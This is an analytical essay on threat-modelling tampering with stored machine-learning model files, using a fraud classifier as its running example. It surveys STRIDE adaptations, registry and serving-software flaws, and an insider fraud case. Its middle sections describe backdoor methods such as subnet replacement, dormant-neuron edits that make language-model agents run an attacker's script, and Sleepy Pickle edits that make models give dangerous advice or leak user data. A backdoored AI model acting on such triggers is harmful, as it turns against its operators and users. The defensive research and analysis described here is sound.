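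Adam Shostack, an author of the early Microsoft article on STRIDE, welcomed the guidance but raised several objections in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). The most relevant here is that it lacks diagrams. A companion document to the guidance describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that the prediction changes from normal to abnormal, and claims that this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and showed that even if the attacker gets hold of the image, the altered copy has no effect until someone puts it back into the clinic's image store, which requires write permission. A diagram would likewise show that tampering with a model file depends on write access. Shostack does not mention that the guidance has no entry for an overwritten production model, but a diagram that included the stored model would have made the omission easy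 to notice.

He was also puzzled by the advice to view trust boundaries differently. As far as he could tell, it amounted to remembering where the training data comes from, which requires a complete list of boundaries, not a new view of them. He also thought that the heavy reliance on review questions implied a security adviser who arrives just before launch. He suggested putting the questions in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?", and asking them while the design can still change. It is partly too late for that with a classifier already in service, but the fraud company will probably move its bucket or rewrite its release job one day, and it could ask the questions before it does.

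Shostack left open whether analysts should treat attacks on machine learning as special cases of STRIDE or build a new model for them. He did not expect people using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks without special training, and the experience with Husky AI also suggests that they need it. Neither his view nor that experience gives much reason to replace STRIDE when the threat is an overwritten model file.

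### Adaptations of STRIDE

Researchers have since tried both approaches. Their methods differ considerably in what they contribute to a review of the model file, partly because most of the researchers were addressing other threats.

Mauri and Damiani begin with the assets. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate and which STRIDE threat matches that property. They redefine the properties for machine learning. Integrity, for example, means that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life. The method would make it hard to overlook the weights, and in their study of the energy company they list "model parameters" as a separate asset, open to tampering and repudiation.

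However, Mauri and Damiani do not describe failures or known attacks for the weights, as they do for seven other kinds of asset, from raw data to the model's outputs. They work through only the training data in full. Their definition of non-repudiation is also less useful than its name suggests, because it requires only that nobody can deny that a model produced a given output. The fraud company could meet that requirement and still not know who replaced the model.

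*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), which is unrelated to the other framework of that name, adapts the six STRIDE categories to generative AI, especially chatbots built on language models. Elevation of privilege becomes persuading a model to ignore its safety training, and tampering becomes "data/model poisoning", with the example of planting backdoor triggers in training data. An overwritten file could fit under that heading, but nothing in the framework directs attention to it. The framework includes model storage in its model layer, but the attacks it lists for that layer extract information from the model. In the one case study, testers sent 50 hostile prompts to a chatbot from the outside, three times each. Such a test may show how a chatbot handles hostile prompts, but it doesn't examine stored files. A team that replaced the original 1999 list with these definitions could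 easily become worse at identifying the threat of tampering with model files.

Zhang and colleagues keep the six ordinary categories and apply them all to every element of a pedestrian-detection system for vehicles. Their diagram has 16 elements, including three data stores, and their table marks tampering as a real possibility for each store. But their discussion of tampering covers images from outside and ready-made models from a supplier, and how the damage from these spreads to later processing steps. The stores do not come up again until the discussion of information disclosure. Readers can see from the table that someone might alter the stores, but they have to work out for themselves who could do it and what would happen.

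Their method does contribute a rule about who takes part. A security engineer led the sessions, the system's architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist pointed out weaknesses specific to machine learning. This arrangement makes sense for a model file because the architect is likely to know that the release job can write to the bucket, and the data scientist is likely to know that a few altered weights could let through one kind of fraud without changing the average results. The useful entry given earlier requires both pieces of knowledge.

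The healthcare model of Jaal and Bahsi is the most useful of the four for this asset, even though it omits the serving program. They looked for conventional and machine-learning threats in a single pass over one diagram, and found 10 conventional and 8 machine-learning threats in the machine-learning part of the system. They class an attacker who gets past the registry's access rules and replaces the model as a conventional threat, and one who uses the same weakness to alter the existing model as a machine-learning threat. For the defender these are nearly the same problem, since a single change to the access rules would hinder both. This is a good argument for one combined review, because two separate teams might each have left the registry to the other.

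The support for the method is modest. Jaal and Bahsi drew the four experts from their own professional networks. They report the experts' survey answers but no trial in which other people used the method. None of these works compares its adaptation with ordinary STRIDE on the same system, so none shows that its adaptation helps a team find more threats.

### How much STRIDE users miss

Researchers have run experiments on STRIDE itself, but none of those described here included a machine-learning model. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students over three runs of a course. In the first two runs, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system that newspapers use to publish digital editions. The teams used a published catalogue of 12 threat trees, which are branching checklists of typical threats, and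 had about ten days to finish. Two of the researchers marked every report.

The average team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. About four out of five reported threats were correct, but the teams found little more than a third of the threats present. Results varied widely, with one team finding 53 threats and missing 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The number of correct threats showed no link with the time a team had spent. The average team needed about 25 person-hours, half of them for writing up its findings.

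Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked if it applied to the system and was in the catalogue, but the team did not report it. The students had the catalogue in front of them, so they could have found these threats by checking the list rather than having to think of them. The count excludes threats that are not in the catalogue, such as a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, which a team reviewing a classifier with the same materials could also miss.

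Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared two ways of analysing a diagram. STRIDE-per-element examines each part of the diagram in turn, as in the fraud system, while STRIDE-per-interaction examines each exchange between two parts. Mbaka and Tuma had 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, analyse a home-monitoring system in about two hours. The original experiment used 110 students in larger teams and gave them about four hours.

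| Average per team | Correct threats | Incorrect threats | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, per element | 5.33 | 11.25 | 0.40 |
| Replication, per interaction | 5.90 | 9.50 | 0.43 |
| Original experiment, per element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.62 |
| Original experiment, per interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 0.58 |

The variants differed only slightly in the share of correct threats. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference, and the replication could not show that the variants were equivalent either. The drop from the original to the replication is larger, but the smaller teams and shorter time may explain it. The marking was also strict, as a threat without a description counted as incorrect even if the student had the right element and category. One pair submitted 63 incorrect threats. Mbaka and Tuma did not count overlooked threats, but the original experiment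 did, and its two variants differed significantly in the share of existing threats that the teams found.

The students in the replication often recognised tampering but attached it to the wrong type of element. In the fraud system, a team that made this mistake might record "tampering" against the serving program, tighten control of the program's code and leave the bucket open. The students also identified few repudiation threats, about two per team, and Husky AI also notes that people tend to forget this category. Professionals may do better than students, and the industrial team of 2019 reported no incorrect threats. Even so, the fraud company would be unwise to wait for the right threats to come up in discussion. The model file's route raises six questions about tampering, and the two stores on it add two about repudiation. A team can answer all eight in writing, with names, in an afternoon.

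## What an attacker gains by changing the file

Anyone who can write to the model file is an actor in the team's threat register, but each entry also needs a consequence. An attacker who changes the file can make the classifier perform worse overall, plant a backdoor, or run code on the machine that loads the file. For all three, the attacker needs write access and the changed file must be loaded, but planting a backdoor and running code have further requirements.

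| Effect | What else the attacker needs | Possible result in the fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | A changed file that still loads | The model passes most stolen cards, or blocks most customers |
| Backdoor | A change that makes the model react to a trigger, and a way to put the trigger into an input | Payments with the trigger go through, and the rest score as before |
| Code execution on the host | A format and a loading program that run code from the file | The attacker's program runs on all six hosts |

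### Why one bias moves every score

Many two-class networks end in a single sigmoid unit, which works like the simple fraud model described at the start:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + b)))

The model's odds of fraud, score / (1 − score), equal e^(s + b), where s is the weighted sum of the values arriving from the previous layer and b is the bias. Only s varies between inputs, so adding d to b multiplies the odds for every input by e^d. If an attacker lowers b by 1, the model's odds of fraud for every payment fall to about 37% of what they were, and the payments keep their order from least to most suspicious.

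Changing only b keeps the payments in the same order, so an attacker cannot use it to favour one payment over the rest. Suppose a gang's payments score 0.999. The gang has to lower b by about 4.71 to bring them down to the threshold of 0.9, which also lets through every payment that used to score between 0.9 and 0.999. The company would probably notice that its hosts had almost stopped blocking payments. But a gang that needs only one busy weekend might accept that, so attackers can degrade the whole model for profit as well as for sabotage.

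Embrace the Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* reports a test of this edit on Husky AI, the picture classifier whose threat model listed the stored file as a target. With the last bias changed from about −0.04 to 1, a picture that did not show a husky scored 0.08%. The post reports that the same picture scored 86% with a bias of 100, and concludes that the model would now accept basically any picture as a husky.

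If the last unit is a sigmoid, these figures are inconsistent. A score of 0.08% with a bias of 1 means s is about −8.1, so a bias of 100 would give a score that rounds to 100%. A bias of 10 would give 86% or 87%, so "100" may be a typo for "10". If so, the conclusion is too strong, because a picture with s below −10 would still score under 50%. The post gives the new score for only one picture, which shows that the edit works but not that it works on every picture.

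### What a backdoor requires

For a backdoor in the fraud model, the attacker wants something like

new sum = s + b − k·T(x)

where k is a large number and T(x) is close to 1 for payments with the trigger and close to 0 for all others. Lowering the bias amounts to setting T(x) to 1 for every payment. The difficult part of a backdoor is building T, a detector for the trigger, out of the model's own weights.

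Some models are too simple to hold a backdoor that responds only to a specific input value. If a fraud model is a single weighted sum, an attacker cannot let through only payments of exactly £412.37 by changing the weight on the amount, because that changes every score in proportion to the amount. A network with several layers can single out such a value, because the non-linear steps between layers allow a few units to respond to a narrow range of inputs and stay near zero elsewhere.

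Embrace the Red also tried to add a backdoor to Husky AI by training it further. The trigger was a large purple dot in the lower right corner of a picture, and the imagined attacker had the model file but none of the original training or test pictures. The first attempt used a single picture with the dot, labelled as a husky. A completely white picture then scored more than 70% as a husky, so the model had partly learned the wrong association. Training again with a white picture labelled "not a husky" mostly fixed this, and the model now classified pictures with the dot as huskies.

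But most of the other test pictures checked also scored higher than before. Embrace the Red reports an accuracy of 71% on a set of 1,316 pictures, down from the mid-80s. If the starting figure was 85%, the model was making about 180 more mistakes. The detector was reacting to many pictures without a dot, so this crude backdoor made the model less accurate in general. The attacker would not have known how much less accurate, because measuring the loss requires test pictures. The post suggests that mixing dotted pictures into the original training data would work better, but the attacker would then need access to the data as well as the file.

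### Backdoors that barely affect ordinary results

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) leaves the original network unchanged. The attacker adds a small second network that detects the trigger, and a switch that returns the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and the original answer otherwise. The attacker does not need to know how the original model was trained. The attack targets phone apps, which include their model files. In tests with five models, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time, accuracy fell by no more than 1.4%, and each prediction took less than two milliseconds longer. However, anyone who compared the model's list of layers with the original would find the added parts.

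Subnet replacement, which Qi, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), leaves the model's architecture unchanged. The attacker trains a narrow network to respond to the trigger, uses it to overwrite an equally narrow path through the victim's model, and disconnects that path from the rest of the model. The attacker has to know the architecture, which most complete model files contain. The model loses whatever the overwritten path contributed, which is usually little in a wide network. Qi and colleagues reported high success rates on image classifiers with small losses of accuracy.

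The most recent evidence comes from language models used as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands that other software executes. A Microsoft Research blog post of 10 November 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*, introduced an attack called Lazarus, which Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in full in a paper with the same title. Their attacker can modify the weights before the model is deployed but has no control over the agent's software, its standing instructions or the machine it runs on.

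The attack by Zeng and colleagues uses dormant neurons, which they can silence with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each neuron in the last block of layers has weights that determine when it becomes active and weights that determine which tokens it makes more likely. Zeng and colleagues rewrite both sets so that the neuron stays near zero on ordinary text but makes one chosen token much more likely after the trigger. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons, each responding to the trigger together with the part of the command already written.

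Zeng and colleagues prove that this can work with little change to ordinary predictions, provided that a few conditions hold. The main one is that a weighted sum of the values reaching the last block can cleanly separate triggered text from ordinary text. To test whether real models meet this condition, they trained simple classifiers on those values. The classifiers did well, particularly when the trigger appeared in a tool's output rather than in the user's request. They also did better than chance on text that stopped just before the trigger, so some of their success may have come from recognising the kind of task in which the trigger tends to occur.

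The table gives results for two of the three models, with a trigger that appeared while the agent was working.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the change | Success when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The paper's summary describes Qwen and the third model, Gemma, as "equally vulnerable" to Nemotron, which seems inconsistent with these figures for Qwen. In ordinary sessions, none of the altered models produced the attacker's command. Zeng and colleagues also compared two altered versions of Qwen with the original. With a single answer per problem, the original solved 61.7% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and the altered versions solved 60.4% and 57.5%. The original completed 41 of 88 terminal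 tasks, and the altered versions each completed 37. Each task was attempted only once, so the difference of four could be due to chance. An operator with only the altered model would have no reason to think that 37 was low.

Zeng and colleagues measured these success rates by giving the model recorded sessions and checking whether it predicted every token of the command, which in these tests only printed a harmless message. They list as a limitation that the rates do not come from agents acting freely. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one live demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author, who changed ten neurons in Nemotron. The agent worked normally on a faulty server program for three turns, met a "connection refused" error, and then told the terminal to download and run an outside script. This shows that the complete attack is possible,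 but a single run is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

An attacker who does not know the agent's software is also at a disadvantage, because each agent program expects commands in its own format. In a separate test, a single change to Qwen was meant to make it produce a deletion command in the right format for each of three agent programs. It succeeded 75% and 26% of the time for the two programs whose formats were in the training examples, and 40% for the third, whose format was not.

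Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He complained that Microsoft gave no detection or false-alarm rates. That is a fair criticism of the blog post, but the paper reports these rates for its own kind of edit. He also warned that a scanner that catches laboratory edits may miss those of an attacker who knows how the scanner works. This is harder to answer, because Zeng and colleagues tested their scanner only on variants of Lazarus. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

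A second Microsoft researcher has drawn more cautious conclusions from similar experiments. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made the language model Phi-2 produce a short marker text by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%). The model's most likely next token stayed the same at every position checked, but the check covered only eight prompts. In the older and smaller GPT-2, the reported shift in ordinary predictions was more than 90 times the study's own limit. Tanveer also stresses that a command written by a model has no effect unless the surrounding software accepts it and has permission to carry it out.

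A fraud classifier has no tools and writes no commands, so changed weights can only make its decisions wrong. The harm depends on what the payment system does with those decisions. The attack might also need fewer neurons, because it has to change only one answer rather than write a whole command. HAMLOCK changed at most three, though it relied on a circuit in the chip for the rest of the attack. None of these studies tested a classifier that works on payment records, and a small one might have few dormant neurons to use. A team should treat a quiet backdoor as feasible for an attacker with write access and some skill, but should not assume that the success rate for Nemotron applies.

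### When loading the file runs code

Whether an attacker can run code by changing a model file depends far more on the file format than on the model. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing program objects, is the best-known format that allows this. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored objects. An attacker can add their own instructions, and Python will follow those too when a program loads the file.

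If the fraud company stored its model as a pickle file, an intruder who controlled the release job could run code on all six hosts, even though the job's account has no login on any of them. The intruder would overwrite the copy in the bucket and wait for the next restart. The code would run with the serving program's privileges, which might let it read card data as well as change scores. The access settings would not reveal this risk, because they would show only that the account can write to a bucket.

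Formats that describe the model as data can have the same weakness if they also allow embedded code. A later post in Embrace the Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* adds a layer containing ordinary program code to the Husky AI file. When the author loaded the altered model, the code printed a message and downloaded a picture from a remote server, in a request that included the machine's name. The layer passed its input on unchanged, so the model's scores stayed the same. The newer Keras format blocks such layers by default, but the safety setting had no effect on the older formats, and at the time Keras used an older format unless the developer chose the newer one. The post also describes a scenario in which developers and data scientists load the file from a network share. In that case, one altered file could reach staff computers as well as production servers.

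An attacker who can run code on a host may still gain little. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the code runs in an unknown environment, where restricted privileges, isolation from the rest of the machine and limits on outgoing traffic can prevent serious damage. Its researchers developed Sleepy Pickle partly to get around these limits. The instructions added to the file change only the model as Python loads it, by altering some of its weights or replacing the functions that handle its inputs and outputs.

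The researchers demonstrated the technique on language models:

- They altered a few weights of GPT-2-XL so that it recommended drinking bleach for flu. The added instructions made the file less than 0.1% larger, and they checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
- They made a model record its users' private data and hand it over to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word.
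- They made a model add malicious links to its summaries of web pages.

Data theft has the most serious implications for design. A firewall can stop a program on the host from contacting the attacker's server, but it has to let the model's answers out to customers, and the stolen data leaves inside those answers. A classifier that returns only a score can leak much less in each answer, but it could still leak data a little at a time.

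Sleepy Pickle alters a model's weights only in memory, but the file that carries the added instructions is on disk and differs from the approved version. Trail of Bits says that the attack leaves no trace on disk and that a static comparison cannot detect the changes to the model, which is right about the altered weights but too strong for the attack as a whole. The claim fits better if the attacker hides the instructions in another pickle file that the same program loads. The model file would then match the approved copy exactly, but the model in memory would still be altered.

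A format that cannot run code prevents this effect but not the other two. Trail of Bits recommends SafeTensors, which stores only numbers and their descriptions. If the model used SafeTensors, the intruder in the bucket could no longer reach the hosts through the file, but could still lower a bias or plant a backdoor.

### The argument from host control

An engineer who has followed the story so far might object to giving tampering its own line in the register. The objection runs as follows:

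1. Whoever can write the model file already controls the host that runs the model.
2. Control of the host gives an attacker everything that tampering with the file would give.
3. So tampering adds nothing to the threat of a host takeover, which the register already contains.

The argument fails for the fraud system, although it appeals to teams with long registers and would save them some work if both premises were true. Premise 1 is false there because data scientists can write to the registry and the release job can write to the bucket, but neither has any rights on the six hosts. The data scientists' accounts and the release job are also the most likely starting points for an intruder who wants to change the file. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft lists three ways to get the access Lazarus needs: a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Lazarus works without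 any control over the victim's machine.

An attacker who can change a pickle file can use it to take control of the host that loads it. If the team deletes the entry for tampering and keeps only the one for host takeover, its threat register will no longer contain a record of how an account with write access to the storage bucket, but no login on the host, could take over that host. The team might then spend its budget on administrators' passwords and leave the bucket as it is.

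Premise 2 is more plausible. An intruder with full control of a host can change the model in memory, replace the serving program or simply return whatever score they like. While they stay there, tampering with the file gives them no control over that host's decisions that they don't already have. But the premise fails once we consider how long the effect lasts, how easy it is to notice and how many hosts it reaches.

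| | Control of one serving host | A changed file in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ends when the company rebuilds the host from a clean copy | The rebuilt host loads the changed file again |
| Stealth | May involve a strange program, login or network connection | With changed weights alone, the serving program runs exactly as usual |
| Spread | One host, so about one payment in six | All six hosts, once they have restarted |

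Persistence is the most damaging of these gains to overlook. Suppose the company finds an intruder on one host, wipes the machine and reinstalls everything. If the intruder had also used stolen release credentials to replace the model file in the bucket, the clean machine would load the bad model within minutes, and the staff would believe the incident was over.

The stealth row needs a qualification, because an intruder who controls a host can also alter only the weights, and the two cases then look much alike from the outside. But the intruder must first get onto the host, which may leave traces that a routine-looking write to a bucket does not. If the changed file runs code, it can be detected in the same way as any other malicious program.

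An attacker can also start from the hosts. With an administrator's account that works on all six, the attacker can affect as many payments as by changing the file in the bucket. Permissions determine whether the account can also be used to change that file. In the fraud system, the hosts can only read from the bucket, so an intruder on a host would need separate credentials to change the stored file.

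For some systems, a separate threat model entry for tampering with the model file would mostly repeat the entry for host takeover. This is the case when one machine both stores the file and runs the model, only that machine's administrators can write the file, and a rebuild also restores the file from somewhere the intruder could not reach. Husky AI's tampering experiment came close to this arrangement. The imagined attacker copied the new file over the old one and then had to restart the web server or wait for somebody else to do so. Someone who can already overwrite files and restart the web server on a single machine has little left to gain from changing the model file.

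This also holds for part of the fraud system. Changes that an administrator makes to the model in a host's memory can go under host takeover, as long as that entry lists wrong decisions as a consequence. Otherwise the people who clean up after an intrusion may look only for stolen data and never review the payments the host approved while it was compromised. The registry and the bucket need separate entries, because the people and programs that can write to them have no other way to control what the hosts decide.

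## Access paths through the operator's own systems

The registry and the bucket deserve separate entries only if somebody could get from a write there to a decision about a real payment. The steps in between form an access path, the sequence by which an attacker gets a changed model file loaded in production. A path is complete when it meets three requirements:

1. The attacker can write to a copy of the model that production will read.
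2. A load event follows.
3. The change survives until the serving program uses it.

An attacker who overwrites a model file also needs the server to load the new one. In Embrace the Red's attack on Husky AI, the replacement model file had no effect until the web server restarted.

Embrace the Red suggests that an attacker who doesn't want to wait for a load event might find a way to crash the server process, so that it restarts and reads the changed file.

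In the fraud system, the second and third requirements conflict. The hosts restart most predictably after a release, but by then the release job has overwritten the bucket's copy with the new version. An intruder who changed the file a week earlier would lose the change just before the restart that would have loaded it. The intruder needs either a restart between releases, such as after a crash or a security update, or a chance to write to the bucket after the job finishes and before the hosts restart. If the company releases a model every day and never restarts its hosts at other times, the intruder has only that short gap. If it releases twice a year, a changed file can stay in the bucket for months, and any restart in that time would load it.

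A hash check at load time can also block an access path. Embrace the Red had the web server hash the model file at start-up and exit if the result didn't match the expected value. It intended to keep that value in a separate metadata file, so that an attacker would have to change two things, but the sample code writes it into the program. The separate file helps only if the attacker lacks permission to change it, so storing it in the same folder as the model, with the same permissions, would add little. With the check in place, an intruder who can write only to the model file can no longer alter the classifier's decisions, but can still prevent it from starting at the next restart.

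### The file's route, stop by stop

A team can find the complete paths in its own system by following the file from storage to use and asking the same questions at each stop. In the fraud system, each host downloads the file from the bucket to its own disk at start-up, and the serving program then reads it from the disk into memory.

| Stop | Who may write | What an attacker needs | What moves the file on | Record left |
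|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Data scientists | A data scientist's login, or a flaw in the registry | The release job runs after an approval | Upload log and approval record |
| Release job | Engineers who can edit the job | An engineer's login, or control of the machine that runs the job | The job writes to the bucket | The job's log and the edit history of its script |
| Bucket | The release job | The job's credentials, or a cloud administrator's | A host starts up | Storage log, if the company has switched it on |
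| Host disk | Administrators | An administrator's login | The serving program starts | The host's own audit log |
| Host memory | Administrators and the serving program | The ability to run code on the host | Nothing, because the route ends here | Often none after a restart |

A change in the registry must pass through the most steps before it reaches the running model. The release job copies each version once, soon after its approval. If an intruder overwrites version 8 in the registry a day later, nothing reads the altered copy unless the company releases version 8 again, for example because version 9 has failed. But if the intruder overwrites it before the job runs, the job copies the altered file to the bucket, and the bucket's log shows an ordinary write by the usual account. MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, warns that malicious models in a registry may affect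 many systems that pull from it.

The second row adds people missing from the earlier list of three writers. The bucket's settings allow only the release job to write to it, but anyone who can edit the job's script can change what it writes.

On a host's disk, the path normally fails at the third requirement, because the host downloads a fresh copy at every start and overwrites the altered one. The path is complete if the start-up script skips the download when a file is already there, perhaps to save time. The data-flow diagram doesn't show whether the script does this, so somebody has to read the script. A change to the model in memory, by contrast, needs no load event and lasts only until the next one.

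Some accounts can reach the model file in several places. The fraud company might employ a cross-team operations engineer like the one Zhang and colleagues describe, and give that person write access to the registry, the bucket and the hosts. An intruder who stole the engineer's password could then tamper with the file in any of the three, and could pick the one with the poorest records.

The host's own log is the weakest record in the table, because an administrator who can change the model file can probably edit the log too.

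### Leaked keys and loose storage permissions

A Microsoft employee who was contributing to open-source AI models put a link to a storage account in a public GitHub repository. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder in without a login. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the token was overly permissive and had exposed internal messages and backups of two former employees' workstations. Wiz, the security company that discovered the problem, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token gave full control instead of read access, so anyone with the link could delete or overwrite files. The repository's instructions were to download a model file from the link and feed it to a script.

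Wiz reported the token on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed terabytes of sensitive data*. ThreatDown also quotes Wiz's warning that an attacker could have used the token to put malicious code into every model in the account. Wiz does not claim that anybody did this. People who downloaded the models would have loaded them on their own computers, not in one of Microsoft's production systems.

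The link covered the whole storage account instead of just the published models, and it allowed writing as well as reading. The broad scope exposed the messages, but only the write permission put the models at risk of tampering. An intruder with an administrator's stolen key could do much the same as somebody who had found this link. When the fraud company lists who can write to its bucket, it should include every key and token that grants write permission, because anyone who holds one can use it.

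Loose permissions are also common in container registries, which store packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser found over 8,000 such registries exposed to the internet, containing 1,453 AI models. About 70% of the registries had overly permissive access, such as permission to upload. That figure covers all the registries, so we can't infer from it how many of the models an outsider could have replaced. It is also unclear how many of the packages were still used in production, and an attacker gains nothing by tampering with a package that is never loaded.

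Oliveira and Fiser simulated the tampering themselves, so PromptRiskDB, which reproduces records from ATLAS, lists the case as an exercise, dated September 2023. No single patch can fix the problem, because each registry's owner has to correct that registry's settings. The consequences could also be worse than tampering with a bucket that holds only model files, because someone who replaces a whole package replaces the program as well as the model.

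*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, helps explain how such weak points arise. Different teams typically train, fine-tune and deploy a large language model, and the model sits in separate storage between these stages. Badly configured permissions on that storage, or weak signing, could let a malicious insider change the weights unnoticed. The Coalition also calls storage a common route for insider threats, but gives no figures or incidents to show that it is common. A small classifier usually has fewer handovers, though the fraud company's single file passes through two stores.

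### Flaws in registries and cloud platforms

A registry should prevent one user from replacing another user's approved model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a flaw in this protection in MLflow, an open-source program for recording experiments and storing models. When configured to handle file uploads itself, MLflow did not check permissions for files uploaded in several parts, so a user with a low-privileged account could overwrite other users' files.

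At the fraud company, an intern on an unrelated project would have had enough access to tamper with the fraud model. The registry's settings might correctly show that the intern had no rights over the model, but the upload route did not enforce them.

GitLab lists poisoned models, and code execution when someone loads them, as possible results. It classes the attack as also needing action by another user, which fits the second requirement because overwriting the file has no effect until someone loads it. The entry describes a flaw and mentions no victims. It is inconsistent about which version fixes the flaw. The description gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but lists 3.10.1.dev0 as affected, while the version field gives 3.11.0-rc.1 as the minimum. An operator would be safer requiring at least 3.11.0-rc.1.

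Another MLflow flaw published that month let any logged-in user of the affected versions list every version of every registered model, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026). This could help an intruder choose a target, but would not by itself let them write to it.

Attackers could exploit a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning, without write access to the operator's storage. Vertex AI Experiments, one of the service's tools, gave storage buckets predictable names. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an outsider without an account could create a bucket with the expected name before the customer did, and then steal or poison the customer's models or run code in the customer's environment.

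A list of everyone who can write to the fraud company's buckets would not reveal this path, because the list could be correct while the software was using somebody else's bucket. The team also has to check who owns the buckets its programs read from. Vertex AI Experiments is a development tool, so an attacker would reach production only if the operator deployed a model from the affected bucket. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the flaw has been patched with no action required from customers, and that there was no known exploitation as of February 2026.

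### The release job

There is less public evidence for a compromised release job. Microsoft's list for Lazarus includes a compromised pipeline only as a possibility. The reason to include the job in the threat model is its position in the release process.

The job reads from the registry and writes to the bucket, so an attacker who controls it does not need to break either store's access rules. They can edit its script to fetch a different file, or alter the approved file before uploading it. The registry still holds the correct version 8 with a valid approval, and the bucket's log shows a write by the right account at the expected time. If the job also signs the file, the altered copy receives a genuine signature. The company could discover the change by comparing the bucket's copy with the registry's, as long as a program other than the release job does the comparison.

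An attacker who controls the job can also alter every release just before the hosts restart. This avoids the timing problem of writing directly to the bucket, where the next release may undo the change.

### Serving software

Jaal and Bahsi argue that conventional attacks often have to come before attacks on the model itself. In their example, an attacker might use a flaw in a network service to get into a model repository and steal a file. Access to a serving program may let an attacker do more, because some of these programs accept new models over the network and load them immediately, without a restart.

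In 2023, TorchServe had a group of flaws that the security company Oligo discovered and named ShellTorch. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, TorchServe's management interface accepted outside requests by default and required no login, so anyone who could reach it could upload a malicious model. The default settings also let users make TorchServe load a model from any web address, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023).

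Oligo found thousands of publicly exposed servers and reports that an example exploit appeared in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, shortly after the disclosure. This made attacks easy to carry out, but it is not evidence that anybody altered a production model. According to The Hacker News (2023), version 0.8.2 addresses the flaws. Updating may not be enough, because according to GitLab the operator is responsible for setting the list of permitted addresses. TorchServe's current documentation describes a stricter default, which blocks new models on a running server.

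An attacker who loads a second model onto a host does not affect payment scores while the payment application still sends its requests to the first. To change the scores, the attacker has to replace the model that the application uses or go on to take over the server. According to Oligo, the ShellTorch flaws made such a takeover possible.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a more recent flaw in Triton that an outsider could exploit by sending requests, without having an account or uploading a model. An error message revealed the name of a private area of the server's memory, and a public feature for sharing memory accepted that name without checking who owned the area. The outsider could then read and write there, and potentially take control of the server. The flaw was in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python, but other parts sometimes use it internally, so operators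 with other kinds of model may also have been exposed.

Wiz lists manipulated model outputs as a possible consequence but did not demonstrate any. It reported the flaws to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07, released on 4 August. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) records no known exploitation two days later, but that was too early for a lack of reports to mean much.

In the fraud system, an attack like this could arrive through the payment requests, which a team would not examine if it followed only the model file. The attacker would control a host's memory without changing the stored file, so rebuilding the host would normally end the effect, as with any other host takeover.

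### An insider with permission

Jian Wu, who built price-forecasting models at the investment firm Two Sigma, allegedly altered deployed models without any break-in. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises his indictment. Prosecutors allege that the firm approved and released his models, and that he then secretly changed their parameters to increase his pay. The firm awarded him about $23 million in year-end compensation. When it uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

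A parallel civil complaint, described in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), covers at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC, the US financial regulator, estimates the harm to clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. These claims remain allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025.

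The models made forecasts rather than classifying inputs. Neither announcement specifies whether the parameters were learned weights in a model file or values stored elsewhere. Otherwise, the alleged changes fit the strict definition of tampering well, because they were unauthorised, came after approval and altered models the firm was trading with. Prosecutors also allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. Such testing could deceive the people who approve a model, but it falls outside the definition because it comes before approval.

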